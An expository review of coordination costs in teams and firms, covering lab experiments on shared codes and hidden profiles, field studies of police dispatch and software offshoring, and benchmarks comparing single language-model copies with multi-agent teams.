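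The experiment also doesn't show who should own anything, since the "firms" had no assets and the "merger" only changed who talked to whom. Two pairs working for the same company in separate rooms would also have developed separate codes. The six minutes are therefore the time lost by moving the boundary between units.

A later experiment, reported in *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments* (Feiler and Camerer, 2010), let people choose whether to merge. After learning a code, participants stated how much extra pay they would need to join a merged group, and the two who asked for the least joined. On average, participants judged the cost of merging fairly accurately, but those who joined underestimated it. Suppose a merger will cost each member $4, and five people estimate the cost at $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6. The average estimate is right, but the two people with the lowest estimates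 ask for the least pay and join, expecting to lose only $2 and $3.

The bids gave participants different interests, because each could profit by asking for more. People who shared one payoff could tell each other their estimates and use the average. They would still bear the $4 if they merged, but they would know about it beforehand.

### Agreeing on a code

Foss points out that even perfectly rational players can fail to coordinate when two ways of matching are equally good, because neither player has a reason to pick one over the other. In *Communication and action predictability*, pairs tried to cooperate in a modified game of rock-paper-scissors without communicating. About half the pairs did better than chance by making their choices more predictable.

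In *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, Selten and Warglien (2007) studied how people build a code when they cannot use ordinary language. The 152 participants worked in anonymous pairs through computers. Both members of a pair saw the same geometrical figures and gave each figure a string of letters. In each round the computer chose a figure and a sender at random. If both members had given that figure the same string, each earned 10 talers, worth 20 euro cents. The sender also paid two or three talers for each letter.

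Because of these charges, the two players' pay was not identical in any one round. But each player was equally likely to be the sender, so both had good reason to want a cheap, shared code. Even so, only 28 of 57 pairs had a common code after 60 rounds. In a version with fewer letters, 5 of 19 pairs did, though this difference could fairly easily be due to chance.

Pairs did better when one member made most of the changes and the other kept their code. Suppose one player calls a circle R and the other calls it S. They still disagree if both switch to the other's letter, but agree at once if only one switches. People with the same goal can therefore benefit from having a leader, even if the leader knows no more than the follower and owns nothing.

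Some pairs used a rule instead of learning each string separately. For example, R could stand for a circle and Z for a cross, so that RZ meant a circle with a cross inside. Such a rule also covers new figures. In one session, Selten and Warglien showed 36 new figures once each. The five pairs with such a rule earned an average of 635 talers, compared with 211 for the 12 pairs without one. When the same figures recurred, arbitrary codes often did better.

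In *Organizational codes in the lab*, Camerer and Weber (2003) used the office pictures to test leadership. One manager described four of eight pictures to three employees. In some groups the same person managed throughout, and in others the role rotated. Each employee earned 60 cents a round, minus a cent for each second and 10 cents for each mistake, and the manager earned the employees' average. This aligned their interests closely but not perfectly, because an employee lost nothing when a colleague made a mistake.

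Times fell from about a minute to about 15 seconds over 20 rounds. Groups with a permanent manager were faster and earned more than groups that rotated the role, and they stayed ahead when they had to describe new pictures. But they were worse at taking in a new employee. In three of the 12 permanent-manager groups that gained a new employee, the manager more or less gave up on the newcomer, who then got between 1.8 and 3.4 of the four pictures wrong per round. The managers who gave up also reduced their own pay. This never happened in the groups that rotated the role. Some of the differences between new employees were only weakly significant.

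Rotating the role may also have changed what people wanted. In further sessions, members finished with a game in which each could keep a token worth 5 cents or give the group 10 cents, which was divided equally among four people and so returned only 2.5 cents to the giver. Members of the rotating groups gave more. Camerer and Weber tentatively conclude that sharing control of the code made it less efficient but improved team spirit. If so, the way a group coordinates can affect how closely its members' interests match later.

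Larger groups also have to decide who talks to whom. According to *When three's a crowd*, experiments have repeatedly shown that pairs can quickly form a common code, but extending this to larger groups is "not straightforward". Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026), in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, studied 93 teams of five people. Each member saw several abstract shapes, and the team had to work out by text message which shape they all had. Participants received $8 for an hour and $1 for each shape they identified correctly. Reagans and colleagues describe the teams' incentives as aligned, although each member submitted an answer and did their own typing.

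The median team sent 104 messages and took 8.9 minutes in the first trial, compared with 34.5 messages and 1.2 minutes in the fifteenth. Only about a fifth of teams completed all 15 trials, so some of this improvement may reflect which teams stayed. Teams developed a shared language fastest when all members could write to each other. In another arrangement, two central members could write to everyone, but the other three could write only to those two. The whole team shared a bonus, but Reagans and colleagues report that the two central members competed until one of them became the clear leader, which probably slowed the team down.

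### Paying for a message that helps someone else

In several of these experiments, the sender of a message bears its cost while others share the benefit. A selfish sender may therefore send too few messages, just as workers do too little work when they share the output but each must supply their own effort.

Duffy, Hartwig and Smith (2013) studied a game in which a sender and a receiver both earned more when the receiver guessed accurately, but the sender paid for a more elaborate message. When messages cost more, the players used a smaller language, as a team weighing the cost against the benefit would. Senders also communicated more than the theory of selfish players predicts, which may have brought them closer to what would be best for the pair. People may therefore behave more like a team than their pay gives them reason to.

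Conflict over the information itself does much more damage. Weber and Camerer describe experiments from 1998 by Andreas Blume and colleagues, in which players had to give meanings to symbols such as * and #. Players with common interests developed a language, but players did much worse when the sender wanted to hide what the receiver wanted to know.

### When everyone depends on the least effort

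People who have a common code can still get stuck with a bad plan. The best-known evidence comes from weakest-link games, which John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested in 1990. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. Each student's pay in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

If every student chose effort level 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70, but a student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. Within a few rounds, the lowest effort had fallen to 1 in every group. Fixed pairs playing the same game mostly reached 7.

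All the students preferred that everyone choose 7, but their interests were not identical, because each paid for their own effort. A student who moves from 1 to 7 risks losing 60 cents to gain 60. The move is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else will choose 7 is above 50 per cent.

Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a version in which effort was free, so everyone in a group always received the same pay. Nearly all the students soon chose 7. Free effort aligned their interests, but it also removed the waste that occurs when some people work hard and others don't, so choosing 7 could never lower anyone's pay.

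In a team in the strict sense, effort would still have a cost, but the members would share it. In a group of 15, one member's move from 1 to 7 would then cost each member 4 cents. If the others also chose 7, everyone's pay before effort costs would still rise by $1.20. The move would be worthwhile if the chance that all 14 others chose 7 was more than 1 in 30. If the others decide independently, each would have to be about 78 per cent likely to choose 7, compared with 95 per cent when effort is private. A common payoff thus makes it much easier for a group to move away from everyone choosing 1, but a member who expects several others to choose 1 should still do the same.

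Camerer and Weber describe two ways groups have done better without sharing the cost of effort. Marc Knez and Camerer found that effort fell when two small groups merged, but rose sharply when the experimenters announced a small bonus for efficient groups. In experiments published in 2006, Roberto Weber started with two people and slowly added others. Some groups grew to 12 members while keeping effort well above the minimum, which groups that began with 12 failed to do. It was crucial that newcomers knew the group's history, which gave them a reason to expect high effort from people they had never worked with.

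Some errors don't come from misjudging what other people will do. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (Frydman and Nunnari, 2021), participants chose whether to invest. Investing paid 63 if the other player also invested and 47 if not, while not investing paid an amount that varied from round to round. The players' pay was not identical, since one could lose by investing alone while the other did not. Participants later played against a computer whose strategy they knew, and still made errors. From these errors, Frydman and Nunnari estimate that about half the noise in people's choices came from imprecise handling of the payoffs. Aligning the players' interests would not by itself remove this imprecision.

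### Facts that the group has but does not use

Groups can also make poor decisions because members leave out what only they know. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good qualities and four bad ones. When every member read all the facts, 83 per cent of groups chose that candidate. In another version, each member read about all four bad qualities but only two of the good ones, and no two members read about the same good quality. Each group still had all the facts between them, but only 24 per cent chose the best candidate. Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile.

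This can happen even if everyone is trying to help. Suppose each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four then has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one. Members also tend to favour the wrong candidate before the discussion begins.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of such tasks, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Meeting in person instead of communicating by computer made no clear difference.

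The students in the original study earned nothing for choosing correctly, so their common goal came from the instructions rather than a shared payoff. In 2004, Gwen Wittenbaum and colleagues argued that members of such groups may hold back facts for personal reasons, such as wanting to be liked or to get their favourite candidate accepted. The pooled result may therefore partly reflect conflicting interests. It also measures the loss from bad decisions but not the time groups spent talking. A group might avoid that loss by having each member read out every fact, but the meeting would then take longer.

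People can leave out important information even when they earn money for passing it on. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) ran experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and passed it on in a recorded voice message. They could earn a bonus if their message changed listeners' beliefs about as much as the original did. Other participants heard either the original or a passed-on version and earned money for accurate beliefs. Speakers and listeners did not receive the same pay, but speakers had no financial reason to mislead anyone.

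The researchers varied whether the forecast was high or low and how reliable it sounded. Passing it on reduced the effect of the forecast's level on listeners' beliefs about that level by 34 per cent, and the effect of its reliability on their beliefs about that reliability by 91 per cent. After one person had passed the message on, listeners changed their economic beliefs about as much in response to a forecast that had originally sounded unreliable as to one that had sounded reliable. In a 2026 version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues report that this made later decisions substantially less efficient.

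The speakers remembered how reliable the forecasts were and could report it accurately when asked. Most also said that reliability mattered as much as the forecast. A majority chose to have their bonus depend on conveying reliability, because they expected that to be easier. But they often did not think of reliability while speaking. When a note on the recording screen reminded them to mention both, the extra loss of information about reliability disappeared. If the part plant tells the assembly plant that a delivery will come on Friday but forgets to say that this is only a guess, a form with a space for "how sure are you?" might prevent the mistake. Someone would still have to think of adding the space, and people would have to fill it in.

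More communication does not always help a team. *Silence is golden* (Charness, Cooper and Grossman, 2025) compared individuals with teams of four on a logic puzzle that people solve in many small steps and on a short question that requires a single insight. Earlier economic experiments had generally found that teams did better than individuals. Here, teams did no better than individuals when messages were free. A tiny charge for each message improved the teams' performance enough that they did better than individuals.

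If the sender pays such a charge, the members' interests are no longer quite identical, since one person can save money by leaving out something useful to the others. Yet the teams did worse when messages were free. A free message still takes time to read and can interrupt someone's thinking. Members who counted each other's time as their own would have a reason to send fewer messages even without a charge, but each would still have to judge whether a message was worth interrupting the others for.

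## Field studies that separate coordination from conflict

People at work always want some things their colleagues don't, so researchers cannot observe a true team in a real organisation. They can instead look for cases where people's incentives stay roughly the same while something else changes, such as how easily they can talk or how much one person's task depends on another's. If the work then slows down, a conflict of interest is unlikely to be the cause, though it may affect how long the delay is.

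### Sharing a room by chance

When someone in Greater Manchester rings the police, a call handler questions them and types a description of the incident into a log. A radio operator reads the log and sends an officer. In *Face-to-Face Communication in Organisations*, Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2020) studied nearly a million incidents from November 2009 to December 2011, when these staff worked in four rooms in different parts of the city. Each operator covered the neighbourhoods around their own room, but a computer passed each call to the next free handler in any room. As a result, the handler and operator shared a room in 23 per cent of cases, essentially by chance.

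An operator in the same room could ask the handler about a log that left something out or contained far more than the operator needed. Sharing a room cut the time until an officer arrived by about 2 per cent, or some 20 seconds of a typical 20 minutes. It also increased the time before the handler was ready for another call by 2.5 per cent, which is less than two seconds on an average of 69. These small averages probably include many incidents that nobody discussed.

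In January 2012 the police moved all the handlers to one building and the operators to two others. Battiston and colleagues compared the same pairs before and after the move and estimated that it lengthened response times for violent crimes by 8 per cent, or about a minute at the median.

Incentives are an unlikely cause, because the queue gave both kinds of incident to the same people, with the same pay and targets. Pairs who had shared a room were no faster than other pairs after the move, so better mutual understanding does not explain the effect either. The evidence also counts against the strongest rival explanation, that people try harder when a colleague can see them. Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in separate work that peer pressure among workers is stronger when managers are less able to monitor them. But the Manchester handlers spent no longer on logs for operators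 in their own room, and the summary lines they wrote were neither longer nor shorter. They also took longer to become available afterwards, which pressure to work hard would not explain.

Conflicting interests did affect how much the handlers helped. Operators are accountable for response times, while handlers are accountable for how long callers wait in the queue. Handlers who spend more time unavailable are also less likely to be promoted. In the month of a handler's performance review, the effect of sharing a room on response time was 2.4 percentage points weaker, enough to cancel the average benefit.

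In the paper's model, the handler chooses an amount of help, x, to minimise

1/(s₁ − x) + ω/(s₂ + πx)

The first term is the average delay at the handler's desk, and 1/(s₂ + πx) is the average delay at the operator's. The numbers s₁ and s₂ measure how many more incidents an hour each person could deal with than actually arrive. The efficiency of communication is π, and ω is the weight that the handler gives to the operator's delay. Suppose s₁ = 4, s₂ = 1 and π = 1:

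| Weight on the operator's delay (ω) | Help (x) | Handler's delay | Operator's delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0 | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 1/4 | 0.67 | 18 minutes | 36 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 1 | 1.5 | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 48 minutes |

If both delays do equal harm, a team would give the operator's delay a weight of 1. This would save 27 minutes compared with a handler who gave that delay almost no weight, but it would still add nine minutes at the handler's desk, because helping takes time.

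The staff all worked for one police force before and after the move, so the study concerns a boundary between units, not ownership. That boundary may not depend on physical separation. Staff in different rooms could send electronic messages but had little opportunity to telephone each other, and Battiston and colleagues accept that a call might have worked about as well as a visit.

### Looking it up or asking

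Easier communication can also change who makes a decision. Suppose a plant manager has to decide whether to accept a rush order. Checking the plant's steel and machine time takes 40 minutes, and asking head office takes 30, so the manager asks. New software then cuts the check to five minutes, and the manager decides alone. If a data network later cuts asking to two minutes, the decision goes back to head office. In Garicano's knowledge hierarchies, people likewise either learn to solve a problem or pass it on.

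*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) tested this prediction on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with better enterprise resource planning, software that combines records such as orders, stocks and production. Production workers had more autonomy where they used computers to design parts and control machines. Managers in firms with these technologies also had more people reporting to them. Both workers and plant managers had less autonomy in firms with data networks.

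Cause and effect could run the other way, since a company that trusts its plant managers may buy them better software. Bloom and colleagues tested their results using differences between countries in telecommunication costs caused by regulation, and the findings held up. Conflict is harder to rule out. A network that lets plant managers ask for advice also lets head office watch them and overrule those whose goals it distrusts. If everyone had the same goal, head office would have no such motive, but the plant manager in the example would still save three minutes by asking. All these decisions move between levels of one company, so they concern the limits of authority, not who should own the plant.

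### Suppliers inside and outside the company

To study the effects of ownership, researchers have to compare work inside a company with similar work between companies. In *Adaptation in vertical relationships*, Gulati, Lawrence and Puranam (2005) did this for carmakers' internal and external suppliers. They define adaptation as a coordinated and cooperative response to change. If a carmaker changes the shape of a door, for example, the supplier of the rubber seal has to be willing to change the seal (cooperation), and the new seal has to fit the new door (coordination). The threat of hold-up affects the supplier's willingness, but even a willing supplier can make a seal that doesn't fit.

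Gulati and colleagues describe each way of obtaining parts by its differentiation (roughly, how far the two sides specialise in their own work) and its integration (how well they combine that work). Ownership doesn't have to determine either one, since two divisions of a carmaker may rarely talk, while an outside supplier may keep engineers at the carmaker's site. Internal and external suppliers are hard to compare mainly because carmakers choose which parts to make themselves. If they keep the parts that need the most adjustment, a difference in how well suppliers adapt may come from the parts rather than from who owns the suppliers. In-house suppliers may also be more cooperative because they have less to gain from demanding a new price.

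In *Technical Dialog as an Incentive for Vertical Integration in the Semiconductor Industry*, Kirk Monteverde (1995) studied the appearance of American "fabless" firms, which design chips but leave their manufacture to other companies. He proposed that a single company has more of an advantage when design and fabrication engineers need more "unstructured technical dialog". A separate factory can make the chip if the designer can send a file that follows published rules. But if the chip works only after engineers from both stages have spent weeks adjusting it together, it may be better for them to work in the same company.

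But engineers at different companies can talk to each other, so the need for dialogue does not by itself explain why one company should own both stages. Hold-up might explain it. A designer who has spent six months working out a chip with one factory would lose much of that effort by switching to another, and the factory could use this to raise its price. If their interests were identical, the factory would have no reason to do so, but the six months of work would still be necessary. Shortages can also lead to integration. After demand for chips surged in 1993, factories ran short of capacity, and design firms had to help pay for new factories. Their need for a secure supply of chips did not depend on whether their engineers had more to discuss.

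### Distance and ownership in software projects

Software projects allow a clearer comparison because they can cross a company boundary, a geographical distance, both or neither. In *The Firm as a Coordination System*, Srikanth and Puranam (2014) interviewed 32 managers at an American and an Indian software company about 60 projects and recorded how staff on each project coordinated their work. Some mainly talked face to face. Others relied on what Srikanth and Puranam call tacit coordination, using shared procedures, or tools that show everyone the latest version of the code, instead of constant discussion.

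| Project staff | Projects | Relied on face-to-face talk | Relied on tacit coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, one site | 8 | 100% | 12.5% |
| Different firms, one site | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| One firm, several sites | 22 | 18% | 82% |
| Different firms, several sites | 20 | 95% | 5% |

When everyone worked in one place, it made little difference whether they had the same employer. On projects spread across several locations, staff from different firms still met in at least one of them. For example, a client's employees in New York talked to the software company's employees there, who then coordinated with their own colleagues in India. This may explain why earlier studies had conflicting results. Studies that found no difference between firms and markets tended to look at suppliers whose engineers worked beside the customer's, while studies that found a difference looked at multinationals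 with distant subsidiaries.

Software companies typically keep 20 to 30 per cent of a project's staff near the client, even though they offshore mainly to save on wages. Suppose a project needs 100 people, who cost £20,000 each offshore and £60,000 each near the client. Keeping 25 of them near the client raises the wage bill from £2 million to £3 million. Some of the extra £1 million may pay for reassuring the client or winning more business, so it is an upper limit on the cost of coordination in this example.

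That is a much larger proportion than the 2 per cent of response time in Manchester, although it measures money rather than time. The police already had a shared log and detailed codes for routine incidents, so conversation only added to a system that worked without it. Battiston and colleagues think talking in person could matter more where problems are more complex and varied, but they also note that the police are under unusual time pressure, which may make a quick conversation more valuable to them.

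Srikanth and Puranam attribute the difference between firms to shared history and authority. In one two-firm project, staff spent four months creating a joint method and learning to use it. Inside the American company, a manager ended a long argument over two ways of storing data by choosing one and telling everyone to stop debating whether it was better.

Two of their cases suggest that shared history can matter more than ownership. American and Brazilian programmers at the same company kept misunderstanding each other until a new manager brought some of the Brazilians to the United States to agree on procedures. Only one project spread across firms and sites relied on tacit coordination, and most of the client's staff on that project had once worked for the software company and still knew its procedures.

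The strongest rival explanation is a conflict over who should change. The software company usually has more developed procedures, but the client has bargaining power and does not want to disrupt its own organisation. A common boss can settle the dispute. If the firms shared one payoff, they would adopt whichever procedures cost less to introduce, and the client's staff would have no reason to resist a sensible instruction from the other firm's manager. They would still need time to learn the new method. Separate companies can make that effort worthwhile by working together repeatedly. Srikanth and Puranam cite a 2004 study by Kyle Mayer and Nicholas Argyres in which firms built up shared knowledge this way and wrote it into their contracts.

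The interviews are therefore relevant to both boundaries, but they do not show what ownership would contribute if there were no conflict. The companies also chose which managers to put forward for interviews, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

An earlier survey of 126 offshored business processes, Srikanth and Puranam's *Integrating distributed work* (2011), found that performance could suffer when offshore work depended heavily on work done onshore. Better communication, a more modular division of tasks and more shared knowledge each reduced the problem. According to London Business School's *Why coordination not knowledge transfer is the key to successful offshoring*, the key to success was continuing coordination rather than transferring knowledge to offshore staff. These results mainly concern units separated by distance. A survey also cannot easily rule out that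 well-run companies both coordinate more and perform better for other reasons.

The survey also suggests that companies invest too little in shared knowledge, perhaps because they don't notice that they need it. *Coordination Neglect* argues that people systematically overlook how tasks depend on each other, communicate too little, and are poor at explaining problems to others. People with identical interests could make the same mistakes.

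### Plants that share an owner but ship each other nothing

*Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2014) used data from across the goods-producing industries of the United States to examine shipments between plants owned by the same firm. About half of the upstream plants, which make things the firm's other plants could use, reported no shipments to those plants. Similarly, the median foreign affiliate of an American multinational ships nothing to its parent. These findings suggest that companies don't own several stages of production mainly to move goods between them more easily, since their plants should then ship a lot to each other.

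Theories in which ownership eases the flow of goods, such as those based on fear of hold-up, cannot easily explain why one company owns both a part plant and an assembly plant if no parts pass between them. They may still explain common ownership of plants that do ship to each other. A company might also own a supplier as insurance, buying from others in normal times and from its own plant in a shortage.

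Atalay and colleagues propose that ownership instead helps companies transfer intangible inputs, such as management know-how. They found that an acquired plant comes to resemble its new owner's business in several ways. A parts plant might learn an assembly plant's way of scheduling work without selling it any parts. Their proposal fits Kogut and Zander's theory that firms exist to share ways of working. But a new owner may also change a plant's products and customers for reasons unrelated to know-how, which could also make the plant more like the rest of the company.

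Of the studies here, this one concerns ownership most directly, but a conflict of interest could also explain the flow of know-how. Suppose it takes 200 hours to teach a plant a scheduling method that saves it £50,000. A company may teach only its own plants because it fears that an independent plant would refuse to pay or would pass the method to a competitor. If all the plants shared one payoff, the company would teach the method wherever the saving was worth more than the 200 hours. Common ownership would then matter only if it shortened the teaching, and the pattern of shipments does not show whether it does.

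## Controlled experiments with copies of one language model

In the field studies, people who worked apart usually also differed in training, habits or employer. Copies of a language model, a program that reads and writes text, allow a cleaner comparison because they all run on the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training. They therefore have the same skills and vocabulary. They also share know-how that none of them could put into words, so they don't face the problem of the Hungarians whose light-bulb machine worked only in Austria.

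Copies do not share context, which is the text and other input each one works from. If one copy reads the part plant's machine log and another reads the assembly plant's orders, neither has the other's information until it gets a message. When a copy runs a test or searches a database, only that copy gets the result. Because the program picks each next word partly by chance, even two copies with the same input may write different plans.

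The costs of teaching each other skills and learning another group's code, described in earlier sections, should thus mostly disappear among copies. The costs of sending facts, reading them and coordinating choices should remain. The boundary between contexts is a unit boundary, and nobody in these experiments owns anything. The experimenters give the copies a common task, but this doesn't guarantee that the copies want the same thing.

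### Counting the cost in tokens

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppliers charge by the token, and computing time also grows with the number of tokens, so researchers can count tokens to measure the cost of communication, which is hard to measure among people. If one copy writes a message of 200 tokens and four others read it, the message uses 1,000 tokens in total. Many models also write thinking tokens, the intermediate reasoning that comes before an answer.

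A team can use less of one resource but more of another, for example less time but more tokens. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a fair comparison should track: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, delay, independent attempts, and uses of outside tools.

The paper also works out how many independent attempts one copy could make for the price of a debate. Suppose K copies debate for T rounds, and after the first round each reads the latest message from every other copy. If the answer makes up a share r of the tokens in a single attempt, the debate costs as much as

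KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

attempts. Five copies debating for three rounds with r = 0.2 use 15 + 8 = 23. The eight extra attempts are the cost of reading each other's messages, about a third of the total.

### One copy against several on the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single copies of a model with teams of copies under the same limit on thinking tokens. The questions required several linked facts, such as who founded a company and where that person studied. The models were Qwen3-30B, a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

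In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps and copies take them in turn. In the subtask design, copies work on separate parts at the same time. The roles design has two copies that solve the whole question, one that collects facts and one that looks for pitfalls. In a debate, two copies answer and then criticise each other, and in an ensemble, several answer independently and a judge picks one answer. These are the average percentages of correct answers across the four models and two sets of questions:

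| Thinking tokens allowed | One copy | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Teams clearly outperformed the single copy only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in any design. With 10,000 tokens, three of the team designs nearly matched the single copy, but it used far fewer of its allowed tokens.

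Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. A message that a copy writes from its context cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does. If one copy has the whole text and uses it well, passing messages can only preserve information or lose it.

The researchers damaged the text given to Qwen3 to see what happens when a copy can't use its text well. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single copy still led. At 70 per cent, the sequential team was clearly better, perhaps because working in steps helped it filter out the random tokens. Adding irrelevant sentences instead narrowed the single copy's lead but did not end it.

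Every design in this experiment started with the full question, whereas the two managers in team theory need each other because each sees something the other does not. The results suggest that dividing up the thinking is rarely worthwhile on questions like these, but the experiment did not test whether dividing up information gathering is worthwhile.

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, compared one copy of a small model (7 billion weights) with a team of three copies acting as planner, executor and critic. Both sides could make the same number of calls to the model while improving their instructions. In the final test on 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded in 76.9 per cent and the single copy in 75.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The team made 32.2 calls per task and the single copy 18.0.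 By the paper's measure, the critic stepped in 163 times and never changed the executor's decision. When the team had two to three times as many calls for improving its instructions, the two sides tied. A stronger model might make better use of separate roles.

A team's advantage over a single answer can come from more attempts, more thinking or communication, and *PACE* tries to separate these. It re-examines a 2025 study by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, in which a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a vote among five copies that never communicated 74.7 per cent, and a debate among five copies 71.5 per cent. The extra attempts raised accuracy by nearly 8 points, and debate reduced that gain by about 3.

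In the studies that allowed teams to be compared with both a single quick answer and repeated independent attempts, teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did no better than the repeated attempts. Six of the nine studies in the whole review were sceptical audits, so the proportion may differ in the wider literature.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a test with Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, on 250 exam-style questions. Five copies debating for three rounds scored 56.7 per cent and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1 per cent and used 13,982. The difference in accuracy is within the range of chance, but the debate used about 40 per cent more tokens.

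### Which tasks are worth dividing

Some tasks gain from a team. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design with the same instructions, tools and computing budget. In independent teams, the copies never communicated, and the system simply joined their outputs. In decentralised teams the copies debated with each other, in centralised teams an orchestrator directed them, and hybrid teams did both.

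| Design | Extra turns | Error spread | Success on all tasks | Success on finance | Success on planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0% | 1.0 | 46.6% | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Decentralised | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Centralised | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Hybrid | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% | 60.4% | 34.6% |

In the finance tasks, one copy could follow the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The planning tasks were short sequences in Minecraft, such as looking up a recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A centralised team divided these steps among three copies, though looking up the recipe took no time and every copy could already see the materials. Because the token budget was fixed, each message left fewer tokens for reasoning. The best team succeeded about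 9 per cent more often than one copy on web searches, but every team did slightly worse than one copy on software repairs.

The error-spread figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause as they pass through a team. An orchestrator can catch a mistake before combining the results, which may explain why centralised teams have the lowest figure. But teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single copies. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, error spread did not significantly predict success on its own, though it seemed to do more damage on tasks that a single copy already did well.

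The most reliable predictor of whether adding copies would help was how well one copy did alone. When one copy succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, adding others usually did not help, since there was less to gain and the messages used as many resources as before. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes this threshold as a practical rule rather than a universal principle. If the rule holds for newer models, fewer of today's tasks will need teams, though people may give the models harder tasks.

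A team may also be worth its tokens if it saves time. Computer scientists have long used Amdahl's law to calculate how much. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, s workers can finish it at most

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one. Five workers can thus be up to 3.6 times as fast when p = 0.9, but only 1.7 times as fast when p = 0.5.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this on programming jobs, each with 20 subtasks, using teams of up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. As the law predicts, teams sped up most when the subtasks were independent. In one experiment the researchers assigned the subtasks, and in the other the copies chose their own while exchanging messages. The median team with assigned subtasks was 1.36 times as fast as one copy, while the median team that chose its own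 was slower than one copy, at 0.88 times its speed.

Self-organised copies edited the same file at once, replaced each other's finished work, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. Their work failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for assigned teams. They also spent more rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. No copy gained from taking another's subtask, so these problems seem to come from the lack of a plan. Selten and Warglien's pairs had a similar problem, and agreed on a code sooner when one member led.

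Self-organised teams coped better with stragglers, copies that take much longer than the rest, because faster copies could pick up unfinished work. The typical gap between the slowest copy and the average was 1.42 seconds in these teams and 2.64 seconds in assigned ones. The comparison favours assigned teams in one respect, because the researchers knew in advance which subtasks depended on which, and the figures leave out the work of finding that out.

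When most subtasks had to be done one after another, assigned teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as one copy, on average, but worked only 1.13 times as fast.

### Two copies changing one program

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different features to add to the same program. The copies worked on separate machines and could message each other at any time. They succeeded only if their combined changes passed the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of one copy adding both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two copies to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

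Each copy in a pair had read about only one of the features but could have told its partner everything. The copies spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages made conflicting edits less common but did not significantly raise the success rate. One pair carefully agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed the values that both pieces of code had to use. Similarly, two plants could agree which of them drills each hole but forget to agree on its width.

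Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures to find their causes. In 42 per cent, a copy had clearly described its work and its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32 per cent, a copy did not do what it had promised, or made a promise that its partner could not check. The other 26 per cent were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

The researchers suspect that training is part of the cause. Models learn to be wary of claims they cannot verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But a copy on another machine often cannot verify its partner's work, and if the two share a goal, it has good reason to accept an honest report.

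### Facts that stay with one copy

Copies also have trouble with hidden profiles, the tasks in which groups of students overlooked facts that only one member knew. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 65 such tasks to groups of copies from 15 models. After discussion, the groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones. A single copy with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 per cent of the time.

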